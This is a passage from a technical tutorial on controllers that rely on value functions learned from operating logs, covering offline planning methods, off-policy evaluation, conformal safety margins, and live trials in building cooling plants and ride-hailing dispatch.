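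An ensemble of dynamics models misses this error for another reason. Every model may correctly predict that adding three units brings the tank to level 5. The same faulty V̂ then evaluates the same state for all of them, so only an ensemble of value functions could give different values for that state.

The weight w is also hard to transfer between tasks. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024) point out in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* that the scale of ensemble uncertainty varies greatly, so a setting that works for one task may fail on a similar one. An analyst who has only a log cannot try several settings on the real system to find the right one.

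### Planning near recorded behaviour

A designer can also leave the cost unchanged and limit how far the controller departs from the behaviour policy. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold learn three functions from a log. One predicts the next state and the stage cost, one imitates the operators, and one estimates the cost over a fixed number of further steps. The third is fitted to recorded sums of cost, so it needs no bootstrapping. The controller is a sampling planner. It generates each input by adding random noise to the imitating policy's output, then averaging the result with the corresponding input from the previous plan. It then averages the sampled sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with a lower cost, and applies the first input of the average.

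The search starts from the imitating policy and spreads as far as the noise allows. In simulation, with as little as 100 seconds of data (5,000 time steps), the planner could outperform the controllers that produced the logs.

Staying close to the data also preserves the operators' weaknesses. The value function reflects the cost of continuing as they did, and the search rarely reaches inputs they would not have considered. For two robots whose logs varied widely in quality, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold trained the imitating policy and the value function without the worst runs, which helped slightly. They still trained the dynamics model on all runs, since a bad decision can show how the system responds just as well as a good one can.

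Sikchi and colleagues compared Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's planner with their own on six D4RL logs from three simulated robots. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's planner averages 33.1. Sikchi and colleagues' planner averages 51.0, using a value function from an algorithm that aims at the best policy the log supports. That algorithm's own policy averages 44.4 without a planner, so a better value function seems to account for much of the difference. However, on the log from the moderately skilled running robot, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's planner scored highest, with 44.6 against 41.5.

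The regularised planner of Sikchi and colleagues looks for a distribution p over plans that minimises the expected planned cost while its KL divergence from a reference distribution p₀ stays below a limit. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the offline version, p₀ comes from a policy learned from the log. The solution is

p(plan) ∝ p₀(plan) · exp(−J(plan)/η),

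where a smaller η corresponds to a looser limit.

In the tank example, suppose p₀ gives level 2 a probability of 49.9%, level 3 a probability of 50% and level 5 only 0.1%, and the estimated totals for these levels are 6.0, 4.2 and 1.8. With η = 1, the probability of level 5 rises to about 2%. With η = 0.25, it rises to 97%. A plan with zero probability under p₀ stays at zero, but a noisy policy gives nearly every plan some probability, and the exponential factor can quickly make a small probability large.

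The result also depends on how the controller picks a plan from p. If it draws 64 plans at η = 1 and executes the one with the lowest estimated cost, it chooses level 5 whenever that plan appears at least once, which happens in 70% of cases. Sikchi and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the sampled plans. This avoids the problem, but an average of two good plans may not be good.

### Familiar plans that the system cannot follow

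*Receding-Horizon Control via Drifting Models* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2026) uses the same exponential weighting to train a network that proposes complete trajectories of states and inputs. The controller generates 64 proposals, computes the cost of each from its proposed states, and applies the first input of the proposal with the lowest cost. The cost is a known formula, so errors in V̂ cannot affect it. However, the proposed inputs may not produce the proposed states, and the controller may select a plan because this mismatch makes its computed cost too low.

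They therefore add a term to the training loss that compares the proposed states with those a learned model predicts for the same inputs. They also prove that

|√(cost when executed) − √(predicted cost)| ≤ ρ + e,

where ρ is the distance between the proposed states and the model's prediction, and e is the distance between the model's prediction and the real system. If the predicted cost is 4, ρ is 0.2 and e is 0.3, the executed cost can be at most 2.5² = 6.25. An analyst can compute ρ for any plan, but e depends on the true dynamics. The result assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the system runs the whole plan without replanning.

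The tests included two simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a small quadrotor. Random inputs made up 80% of the training trajectories. A run counted as a failure if its cost was more than double that of a reference controller with the true dynamics. Without the extra term, the method failed in 90% of runs on both systems. With the term, no runs failed, and costs averaged about 6% above the reference controller's. A sampling planner that optimised freely through the same learned model failed in about 12% of runs.

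These results show that staying close to logged trajectories is not enough by itself, and that a learned model can be more useful as a restriction during training than as something to optimise against. The planning horizon in these tests covered most or all of the task, so the tests do not show how the method would work with a learned terminal cost.

### Restricting the policy inside the value function

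Lin and colleagues leave the planner free and restrict the policy π̂ that supplies the next input when Q̂ is fitted. In costs, their version trains π̂ to minimise the average of

Q̂(x, u) + α log π̂(u|x) − β log μ(u|x),

where μ is now the distribution from which the planner drew its recorded inputs. The α term keeps the policy varied, and the β term raises the cost of inputs that the planner was unlikely to choose. As a result, the fit relies less on values that the data cannot check.

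This version produced the smaller value errors and doubled humanoid scores described earlier. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, however, it raised the average score only slightly. Scores improved clearly on three tasks with a simulated dog but changed little for the simpler humanoid. On two tasks, Lin and colleagues also trained π̂ only to imitate the planner, without using Q̂, and the results were nearly as good. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from avoiding untested inputs, and that the exact strength of the restriction matters less.

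Restricting the policy too early can trap the learner in poor behaviour, so they switch the β term on only after the estimated values pass a threshold. They also argue against restricting the planner, as Sikchi and colleagues do, because that would reduce exploration. This objection matters little when learning from an operating log, because the learner does not explore. Their results also come from a learner that kept collecting data, so the doubled score is weak evidence of what the same restriction would achieve with a fixed log.

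### Limits on unfamiliar states and inputs

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt measure familiarity directly. They train a network M(x, u) that is close to 1 for logged pairs and close to 0 for random inputs in logged states. It has the form

M(x, u) = exp(−λ · distance²),

where the distance is between the network's output for the pair and a fixed target point. The term −log M is then zero for a familiar pair and grows with the squared distance. They add it to the target for Q̂:

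target = ℓ(x, u) + γ · (Q̂(x⁺, u⁺) − log M(x⁺, u⁺)).

This extra term is an *anti-exploration bonus*, the opposite of bonuses that reward a learner for trying new things. It also keeps the policy near the recorded inputs. The designer still has to choose the weight λ, since doubling it doubles the penalty everywhere.

The method also trains on simulated trajectories and uses M to decide when to stop them. The product of M over the steps gives the certainty of the whole trajectory. If M is 0.9 at every step, the certainty falls to 0.35 after ten steps, so a limit of 0.5 would end the simulation after six. M's counterexamples in training are unfamiliar inputs, not unfamiliar states, so it generalises poorly to states outside the log. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt explain that this makes early stopping necessary. They report matching or beating recent competitors on 17 of 24 D4RL logs, with one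 dynamics model instead of a large ensemble.

A designer could also make familiarity a hard constraint, so that the controller could not choose an unfamiliar decision even if its V̂ were very low. In the tank, a limit at level 3 would have the same effect as a large enough penalty, and the designer would not have to choose a weight. But the constraint can destroy recursive feasibility, because the controller may enter a familiar state from which every admissible input leads to unfamiliar ones.

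*Lyapunov density models* address this problem. They replace the familiarity P of a state and input, for instance its share of the log, with the lowest familiarity that the system must accept from then on:

G(x, u) = min( P(x, u), max over admissible u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) ).

Suppose drivers often entered a ramp at speed 3 and then braked to speed 1, but a new limit lets carts brake by only one unit per step. A cart that enters at speed 3 can now slow only to speed 2 on the next step. Entering at speed 3 makes up 20% of the log, but speed 2 on the ramp itself makes up only 0.1%. Entering at speed 2 makes up 5%, and every state that follows it is at least as common. A familiarity limit of 1% on P permits both entries, but after the faster one the solver finds no admissible input. G is 0.1% for the faster entry and 5% for the slower one, so the same limit on G permits only the slower entry.

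The calculation resembles the one for the set Ω, except that familiarity replaces the physical limits, and it is just as hard to do exactly in high dimensions. Like any test of planned states, it is only as reliable as the model f.

### Estimating the new controller's cost from old runs

An operator would like to know what a new controller will cost before switching it on. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from logs of the old policy. The simplest version multiplies the total cost of each logged run by a weight and averages the results. The weight is the product, over all steps, of

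(probability that the new controller chooses the recorded input) / (probability that the behaviour policy chose it).

This works well for one step. At the junction, operators chose the ramp and the lift with equal probability. If the new controller takes the ramp 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 for the ramp and 0.2 for the lift, and the estimate is (1.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5)/2 = 1.4, which is correct.

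Over many steps the weights explode. A ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 13,800 after 100 steps, while a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.00003. A few runs can then dominate the average. The next table assumes 1,000 logged runs of 100 steps, in which operators chose between two inputs at random. The last column shows roughly how many runs of the new controller would give an equally precise estimate:

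| New controller's preference for one input | Largest possible weight | Equivalent number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13,800 | 370 |
| 60% | 83 million | 20 |
| 75% | 4 · 10¹⁷ | fewer than one |

An optimiser is an extreme case because it always chooses the same input in the same state. If inputs are continuous, a logged run almost never contains exactly that input at every step, so nearly all weights are zero. The method also requires the probabilities with which operators chose each input, which are often unknown, and any confounding in the log carries over into its estimates.

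Analysts can avoid the long products by fitting a new Q̂ for the controller or by simulating the controller in a learned model. Both approaches extrapolate to decisions missing from the log, so they may repeat the error they are supposed to find. A pessimistic V̂ is more useful here because if it really lies above the true cost and below the operators' recorded cost, the new controller is probably an improvement.

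Benchmark results provide little evidence of how well analysts can do without trials on the real system. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold searched for the best settings for each dataset and tested the controllers in the simulator. They explicitly leave aside how to evaluate a controller, or choose its settings, without access to the system. A first attempt on a real plant will therefore probably do somewhat worse than their scores.

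### Comparing predicted with realised costs

Once the controller runs, engineers can compare V̂ with the costs that follow. Lin and colleagues could average many simulated runs, but a plant rarely returns to exactly the same state. An engineer there can instead monitor the one-step residual

δ = ℓ(x, u) + γV̂(x⁺) − V̂(x).

If V̂ is right for the controller in operation, the residual δ averages zero. The discounted sum of the residuals equals the realised cost so far plus V̂ at the current state, both discounted, minus the original prediction. The engineer can therefore check the prediction before the task ends.

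V̂ can be inaccurate even when its residuals are small. If V̂ is too low by 10 in every state and γ is 0.99, the average residual is only 0.1 per step, which noise can easily hide. Comparisons over longer periods reveal such errors better but take more time.

A gap between predicted and realised costs can also have harmless causes. If V̂ estimates the operators' cost-to-go, a better controller should produce lower costs than predicted. But the optimiser tends to choose options whose costs V̂ underestimates, which makes realised costs exceed predictions on average, even when nothing has changed. Engineers therefore need to record the usual gap during early operation and compare later gaps with it.

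The comparison covers only decisions that the controller makes. It would reveal the tank's error after one day but would never reveal a penalty that is too high, because the controller avoids the levels where the estimate is wrong. Somebody has to try those levels on purpose to detect that error, for example by filling to 3.2 on a day when a mistake would do little harm.

### Bounds that allow for a new controller

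*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose an engineer records the largest prediction error in each of 200 runs. With a probability of at least 90%, the largest error in the next run will not exceed the 181st smallest recorded error. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the next run must come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and changing the controller breaks this condition.

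*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. The controller uses a bound on the error of a dynamics model as its safety margin. In the paper's example, a system must keep x at or above 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the input moves x in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The old policy always applies a negative input, which moves x safely upwards.

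The engineer measures the model error in these safe runs and sets the new controller's margin accordingly. To meet this margin, the controller applies a positive input, which should raise x according to the model but actually lowers it. A larger margin makes the controller apply a larger input in the wrong direction. For some settings, the new controller is certain to leave the safe region, and the measured error bound never holds.

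The margin determines the controller, the controller determines the errors, and the errors determine the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this circle by updating the margin in rounds:

1. Run the controller with the current margin r, and compute the conformal limit q from the new errors.
2. Choose the smallest new margin r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
3. Repeat with the new margin.

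κ limits how much the model error can grow per unit change in the margin. If r = 2.75, q = 2.3 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is (2.3 + 0.3 · 2.75)/1.3 = 2.40. The extra 0.10 above q covers the model error that changing the controller could add. The updates converge if κ is below 1/3 and each round has enough runs.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to pass through a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the bound was meant to hold in at least 90% of runs. It held in 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration in each round, and 99.8% when recalibration included the extra allowance. The first two methods missed the target, though the vehicle stayed safe in every run with all three. The third was more cautious than the target required. Calibrating once worked well on an inverted pendulum, so the shift from a new controller is not always large enough to matter.

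In the maze experiment, the method needed 200 new runs in each of 20 rounds, which is easy in a simulator but slow in a plant. The method also needs a value for κ. The value given by the formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, although engineers can estimate a smaller one from data.

An engineer could apply the same idea to V̂ by using the realised cost minus the predicted cost as the error. This would require a limit, κ, on how much that error can change when the controller changes, and an operating log cannot supply one for states it does not contain. Weighted conformal methods avoid κ but need the same probability ratios as off-policy evaluation.

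### Which checks reveal a changed environment

Many of these methods compare the new controller with the old data, so they cannot notice that the old data have become wrong. A restriction to familiar states may even do harm after such a change, because it holds the controller to habits that no longer fit. The two earlier examples, a road that ices over and a fall in water demand, show which checks can help:

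| Check | Road ices over | Water demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of states and inputs | Only once speeds or positions become unusual | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | Only once speeds or positions become unusual | No |
| Off-policy evaluation on the old log | No | No |
| Predicted against measured next state | Yes, within a few steps | No, filling works as before |
| Predicted against realised cost | Yes, if costs change | Yes |
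| Conformal limit, checked against new runs | Yes, if it covers model errors | Yes, if it covers cost errors |

In the tank example, the fall in demand raises the realised cost to 2 above the predicted cost. If daily costs vary with a standard deviation of 2, the average over nine days has a standard error of 0.67, so a shift of 2 is three standard errors and easy to detect. An engineer can check a conformal limit that should hold in 90% of runs by counting how often it fails. If it fails in 8 of 20 new runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a limit that held in 90% of runs would fail that often with a probability below one in 2,000.

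All the checks that work need measurements taken after the change, so they limit how long the damage lasts but do not prevent it. An alarm also does not provide a new V̂. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold say their planner can adapt to new goals and constraints without retraining but has no mechanism for adapting to changes in the dynamics. They suggest giving more weight to recent data if the system can keep learning while it operates. Until there is enough recent data, the operator can return control to people or to a simpler controller that does not use V̂ to make decisions.

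## Building cooling and ride dispatch with values learned from logs

DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested learned values on two working cooling plants, keeping the existing rule-based controller as a fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In the same period, the ride-hailing company DiDi used values learned from trips to decide which driver should serve which passenger. Both systems are several years old, but their developers tested them in live operation, while most of the methods described so far have run only in simulation.

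### Choosing settings for a chiller plant

Chillers cool the water that circulates through a building and pass the heat to a second water loop, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers. Fixed rules normally determine which machines run and at what temperatures and flows. Luo and colleagues used a learned controller to set these 12 values every five minutes. The stage cost is the energy the plant uses in one step.

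The controller uses ten neural networks and no separate model of the dynamics. Each network starts from different random weights, takes 50 sensor readings and a proposed set of 12 settings, and predicts 25 numbers. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, which serves as Q̂. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the constrained readings will reach in that time. The training targets come directly from the plant's records after each decision, as in behaviour value estimation, so the fit needs no bootstrapping.

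Each decision takes four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions for each combination.
3. Discard every combination for which the mean prediction of a constrained reading, plus one standard deviation, exceeds the limit.
4. Apply the remaining combination with the lowest mean power plus one standard deviation.

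Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, and three combinations are available:

| Combination | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature with margin | Power with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 305 |
| B | 280 ± 10 | 44.8 ± 0.6 | 45.4 | discarded |
| C | 290 ± 25 | 43.5 ± 1.0 | 44.5 | 315 |

The controller chooses A. B has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit, but not by the required margin. C has a lower mean predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions for C vary more. In 5% of decisions, the controller explores by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean instead of adding it, then choosing at random, with lower results more likely to be chosen. It would then be more likely to choose C, at 265, than A, at 295.

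Control returns to the fixed rules if no combination remains after step 3 or if the plant exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance. Either side can also switch the controller off by hand.

The 15-minute horizon is too short for some decisions. A chiller must not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller would have to predict whether the others can meet the cooling demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for the number of chillers and used the learned values to choose the remaining settings.

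### Savings of 9% and 13%

In each three-month trial, the learned controller and the fixed rules alternated daily. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after every switch so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to conditions that lasted longer.

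Reported savings were about 9% at the campus and 13% at the commercial building, without confidence intervals. The controllers alternated for three months, so each ran for only about 45 days per site. Hours within a day also share much of their weather and load, so thousands of readings provide far less evidence than the same number of independent readings would.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment has spare capacity and the choice of settings matters more. Both trials ran between the cool and warm seasons, so the savings over a whole year could differ. Engineers had also tuned the fixed rules before the trials, so an average plant might save more.

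Luo and colleagues could also explain part of the savings. The learned controller often set a lower water temperature for the cooling towers than the rules did, which increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more.

### A log in which the settings hardly changed

The fixed rules had produced less than a year of data. They always gave the same decision in the same situation, and many settings never changed in the log. Networks trained on this log predicted power well from the sensor readings, but their predictions often didn't depend on the settings. This made them useless for control, because the controller has to compare different combinations of settings.

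Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a low cooling load but less at a high load. The researchers made a few dozen such relationships the main test for deciding whether to deploy a new model. To help models pass, they restricted each prediction to the most relevant inputs and accepted a higher prediction error in some cases.

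Even then, the networks misjudged the effect of running more water pumps. The researchers responded by training only on data from the learned controller, although the rules had produced about ten times as much. The learned controller varied its settings, so the researchers could use its data to separate the effect of each one. But it added only about 300 entries a day, and the site manager expected it to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each remedy helped, because the trials were too short to run different versions side by side.

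This experience supports a complaint in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy with the energy a system saves.

### Constraints that are learned predictions

The controller can check the 59 constraints on the settings exactly, so they hold whatever the networks predict, but the 24 constraints on readings hold only if the predictions are right. Luo and colleagues accepted this because they could not find suitable penalties for violations or guarantee what a future reading would be. The same ensemble estimates both the objective and these constraints, so a change in the plant can invalidate both estimates at once.

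Such changes were common. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and mineral scale build up, then recover as soon as someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that turns the controller's settings into equipment commands.

Correcting a sensor error could cause the controller to violate a constraint. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F in the pipe and saved energy. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, the same setting will produce 47°F in the pipe, above the limit, while networks trained on the old offset may still predict 45°F. The predicted power would also be wrong, because warmer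 water takes less energy to produce.

The margin offers little protection here, because all ten networks learned the same offset and may predict the same wrong temperature. Daily retraining would correct the error slowly, since after 45 days of the controller's own data, one more day adds only about 2% to the training set. The measured temperature reveals the problem much sooner, so the rule that returns control after a large violation matters more than the margin.

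The optimiser's curse affects the constraints too, because combinations whose readings the networks underestimate are more likely to pass the filter. If running close to a limit saves energy, these combinations will often also appear to use the least energy.

In the trials, the learned controller kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as reliably as the fixed rules. Some limits were too tight for either to meet. Others contradicted each other, leaving no allowed combination of settings, and still others ruled out settings that the fixed rules used routinely. The researchers found these errors during operation and worked with Trane to correct them.

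### Is Google's data-centre controller reinforcement learning?

Luo and colleagues describe their method as similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres and call both reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) uses the same term. It describes a controller that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions with neural networks, and selects the best action that meets the safety constraints.

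Other sources classify these systems differently. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes Google's 2016 system as neural-network recommendations, and notes that Lazic and colleagues (2018) criticised the claimed 40% cut in cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres with a different controller, which the *Digital Twin* paper classifies as MPC. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) presents an MPC cooling controller with a learned linear model as an example of reinforcement learning. The 2026 survey of data centres classifies using predictions to tune set points as predictive modelling, and begins its history of learned control with methods that train a policy network alongside a value network.

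The disagreement over whether Luo and colleagues' controller uses reinforcement learning is mostly about definitions. The controller estimates the cost that follows a decision, acts on the estimate, and learns from the results, which fits the usual definition. But its estimate covers only 15 minutes and comes from ordinary regression, so "prediction followed by search" is also an accurate description.

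Later work puts more emphasis on safety. The 2026 survey describes a cooling controller that first imitates existing decisions and then corrects unsafe actions before applying them. It had far fewer temperature violations than a controller trained with penalties and still saved substantial power. Outside cooling, the 2024 review reports that DeepThermal, which learns from historical data alone, improved combustion in four large coal-fired power plants in China.

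### Matching drivers and passengers

Every few seconds, a ride-hailing dispatcher matches open orders with free drivers. If it uses only fares and pickup distances, it may send drivers to places where they will find no more passengers. DiDi therefore estimates a value V̂ for each place, or in some versions for each place and time of day. V̂ is one driver's cost-to-go until the end of the day, with income counted as negative cost, so a place where a driver can expect to earn another 30 has V̂ = −30.

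Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Order Dispatching*, compute these values backwards from the end of the day by averaging over past trips. In costs, the weight for giving order j to driver i is

w(i, j) = −fare(j) + γᵏ · V̂(place and time where the trip ends) − V̂(driver's current place and time),

where k is the number of time steps until the trip ends. The last term compares the trip with leaving the driver free, so waiting has a weight of 0. The dispatcher then solves

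minimise Σ a(i, j) · w(i, j), subject to Σⱼ a(i, j) ≤ 1 for every driver i and Σᵢ a(i, j) ≤ 1 for every order j.

Each a(i, j) is 1 if driver i gets order j and 0 otherwise. The Kuhn–Munkres (or Hungarian) algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment. Unlike the limits on water temperature, these constraints involve no prediction, so no driver gets two orders however wrong V̂ is.

Suppose V̂ is −30 in the city centre and −20 in a suburb. Trip 1 pays 10 and ends in the suburb, while trip 2 pays 8 and ends in the centre. Driver A is in the centre, close to both passengers, and driver B is in the suburb. Either side can cancel, so the dispatcher multiplies each weight by the probability that the trip takes place, which is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. With γ = 1, the weights are:

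| Match | Fares only | Fares and V̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A takes trip 1 | −9.0 | 0.9 · (−10 − 20 + 30) = 0 |
| B takes trip 2 | −4.0 | 0.5 · (−8 − 30 + 20) = −9.0 |
| Total | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| A takes trip 2 | −7.2 | 0.9 · (−8 − 30 + 30) = −7.2 |
| B takes trip 1 | −5.0 | 0.5 · (−10 − 20 + 20) = −5.0 |
| Total | −12.2 | −12.2 |

A dispatcher that considered only fares would give A trip 1, which pays more. A dispatcher that uses V̂ gives A trip 2, because trip 1 would take A out of the centre and reduce A's later income by as much as its fare. If no trip were ever cancelled, both pairings would total −18, because they have the same fares, destinations and starting points. V̂ would then affect only which drivers and orders remain unmatched.

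Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe the version that DiDi put into full operation in one large international city. Its weight, again as a cost, is

−p · [ a · fare* + b · (V̂(s) − γV̂(s′))* − c · pickup* ], with a + b = 1.

Here p is the completion probability, s and s′ are the driver's current location and the trip's destination, and pickup is a penalty such as the pickup distance. The system uses recent averages to rescale each quantity marked with an asterisk to between 0 and 1. This makes a, b and c easier to tune, but the result is no longer an expected cost. In the example, matching A to trip 1 is worth no more than having A wait, but after rescaling it would look better than waiting unless the pickup penalty were large.

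### What the dispatch trials found

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises DiDi's earlier trials. The company used a table of values in more than twenty cities. It then tested a neural network in several more and measured improvements of about 0.5% to 2% in driver income and in the shares of orders answered and completed.

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared a limited version of their dispatcher with a standard one that ignores later income. For two weeks, the two dispatchers took turns every three hours in five cities:

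| City | Calls | Driver income | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The gains came from the larger cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that drivers and orders in small cities are so sparse that looking ahead helps a dispatcher little. They report no confidence intervals for these changes. Each dispatcher took over the drivers wherever the other had left them, which probably made the difference between them harder to measure.

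After the full launch in December 2021, the researchers compared the city with others and estimated a 5.35% improvement in one major performance measure. This evidence is weaker than the alternating trial's because it comes from a single city, where other things may have changed at the same time.

### When the dispatcher changes its own values

The value of a place depends on how many other drivers are there. Suppose the centre produces ten trips an hour at a fare of 10, and a driver can complete two trips an hour. With five drivers there, as in the log, each earns 20 an hour. A dispatcher that uses this figure will send more drivers to the centre. With ten drivers, each earns 10 an hour, and the extra five add nothing to total income.

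When a new dispatcher moves many drivers at once, it causes controller-induced shift, even if demand stays the same. V̂ is the cost-to-go of a single driver, so it doesn't measure the effect of moving many drivers together.

DiDi's system responds by updating V̂ while it operates. It matches drivers and orders every two seconds and updates the values every ten. In costs, the basic update for a driver at s with a trip to s′ is

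V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α [ p(−fare + γV̂(s′)) + (1 − p)γV̂(s) − V̂(s) ].

An idle driver earns no fare and stays at s, so the update moves V̂(s) towards zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each idle entry removes 0.1% of the value. Twenty drivers waiting through fifty rounds of matching produce 1,000 such entries, which would take V̂ from −30 to −11 if no fares came in. The centre then attracts fewer drivers. The deployed system adapts its step sizes, so the actual rate of change differs.

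The correction comes only after too many drivers have gathered. It is also incomplete, because the system updates V̂ before a trip is completed or cancelled, using a completion probability predicted by a classifier trained on past trips. If passengers begin to cancel more often, V̂ can therefore remain too high despite the constant updates.

Values learned during the day also start with little data. When Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tuned the weights in a simulator, b rose from 0.57 to 0.99 over the day in one city and from 0.24 to 0.81 in another, so the dispatcher relied more on V̂ as trips accumulated. They also simulated three cities for three days each. In two of them, online values raised driver income more than a network trained on historical data did (4.3% against 2.9%, and 4.2% against 3.1%). In the third city, which had the most cancellations, the historical network did slightly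 better (1.5% against 1.4%).

Wan and colleagues look for a part of the old values that still holds when demand changes. Between the two periods they compared, the values differed considerably, but over 80% of pairs of states kept the same ranking. Their method therefore fits V̂ to new data and adds a penalty when V̂ reverses a ranking from the old data. The penalty can stabilise the estimate, but the match also depends on how much the values differ. In the two-driver example, the centre could remain better than the suburb, but if the difference fell from 10 to below 2, the dispatcher would switch back to the pairing with the higher fares.

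Another option is to fit the values pessimistically. Hu, Dong and Li (2025), in *Coordinating Ride-Pooling with Public Transit using Reward-Guided Conservative Q-Learning*, first train on a log with conservative Q-learning, then continue training with cautious exploration. In a simulation of Manhattan, this gave 4.3% better total results than online training from scratch and reduced optimistic errors by 5.6%. They did not test it with real drivers.

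### The 2026 comparisons

DiDi's researchers have since found that these value-based dispatchers do worse in simulation than a newer production system. The production system predicts whether drivers will accept and whether anyone will cancel, combines these predictions with other business measures in a handwritten formula, and then solves the matching problem. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in simulators built from logs of three cities. The dispatcher of Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues completed 0.5% to 0.7% fewer orders than the production system, and that dispatcher's predecessor completed 0.6% to 1.1% fewer.

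Liu and colleagues propose a network that takes all drivers and orders in a round as input and builds the assignment one match at a time, removing the chosen driver and order after each match. In a 14-day live trial in three cities, the network alternated hourly with the production system. Compared with that system, it raised the completion rate by 3.9% and the total value of trips by 3.0%, and both changes were statistically significant.

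The live trial did not include the value-based dispatchers, so the evidence against them comes only from simulation. The simulators predicted the size of live effects poorly. In the one city in both tests, the new network raised the completion rate by 1.2% in simulation and 5.4% in live operation. The production system is also a stronger baseline than the shortsighted dispatcher of 2022, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

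Rankings from simulators also depend on how researchers train the methods. In *RideGym*, Zhao, Hu and Li (2026) built a common simulator with real road networks because most groups had been testing on their own simulators. They found that changing the random noise used for exploration during training can change which learned dispatcher ranks highest.

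## When the learned value stands for the wrong objective

The cooling trials measured energy savings, and the dispatch trials measured driver income and completed orders. These were much the same quantities that the controllers optimised, so the trials would not have shown a loss in other things the people affected may have cared about, such as cooling-tower noise or the length of drivers' working days.

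A learned value can represent the wrong objective in two ways. The recorded cost may omit something that matters, so even an exact V̂ leads to bad decisions. Or the recorded cost may be complete, but several objectives fit the log equally well, and V̂ represents one that differs from the intended objective outside the log.

### A harm that nobody recorded

Suppose the water tank is again at level 2, but V̂ is now exact at every level. The controller fills to level 3, where the savings end, at a total cost of 4.2. But the water comes from a shared well, and each unit drawn does the neighbours an unrecorded harm of 3. The intended cost includes this harm, so filling to level 3 costs 7.2, whereas doing nothing would cost 6.

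The usual checks pass because the log contains many nights at level 3, the hard limit is at 5, and the realised cost matches the predicted 4.2.

This kind of harm can also go unnoticed in a cautious trial. If drawing u units harmed the neighbours by 3u², the first 0.31 units would lower the intended cost from 6 to 5.69, because the saving would exceed the harm. Continuing to fill to level 3 would raise the cost to 7.2. An engineer who tried small amounts first would see a real improvement and might conclude that the controller should fill more.

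Researchers can reproduce this failure in simulation because they know what the recorded cost omits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes a task whose true reward adds a political component, with a weight of 10, to the three features in the training reward. At a real plant, somebody has to discover the missing term, for instance by asking the neighbours. Operators who knew about the harm may have filled less than the recorded costs would justify. Their decisions would then be some evidence of the missing cost, although different costs can explain the same decisions.

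### Two objectives that fit the same log

A corridor has cells 0 to 10, and the loading dock was always in cell 10, at the east end, when the data were logged. Each time step spent outside the dock costs 1. In every logged state, the distance to the dock equals the distance to the east end, so either distance fits the log exactly. The operators then move the dock to cell 4. If V̂ represents the distance to the east end, it is 4 in cell 6 and falls towards the east, while the true cost-to-go there is 2 and falls towards the west. A one-step controller that minimises V̂ drives to the east end and stays there, without breaking any limit.

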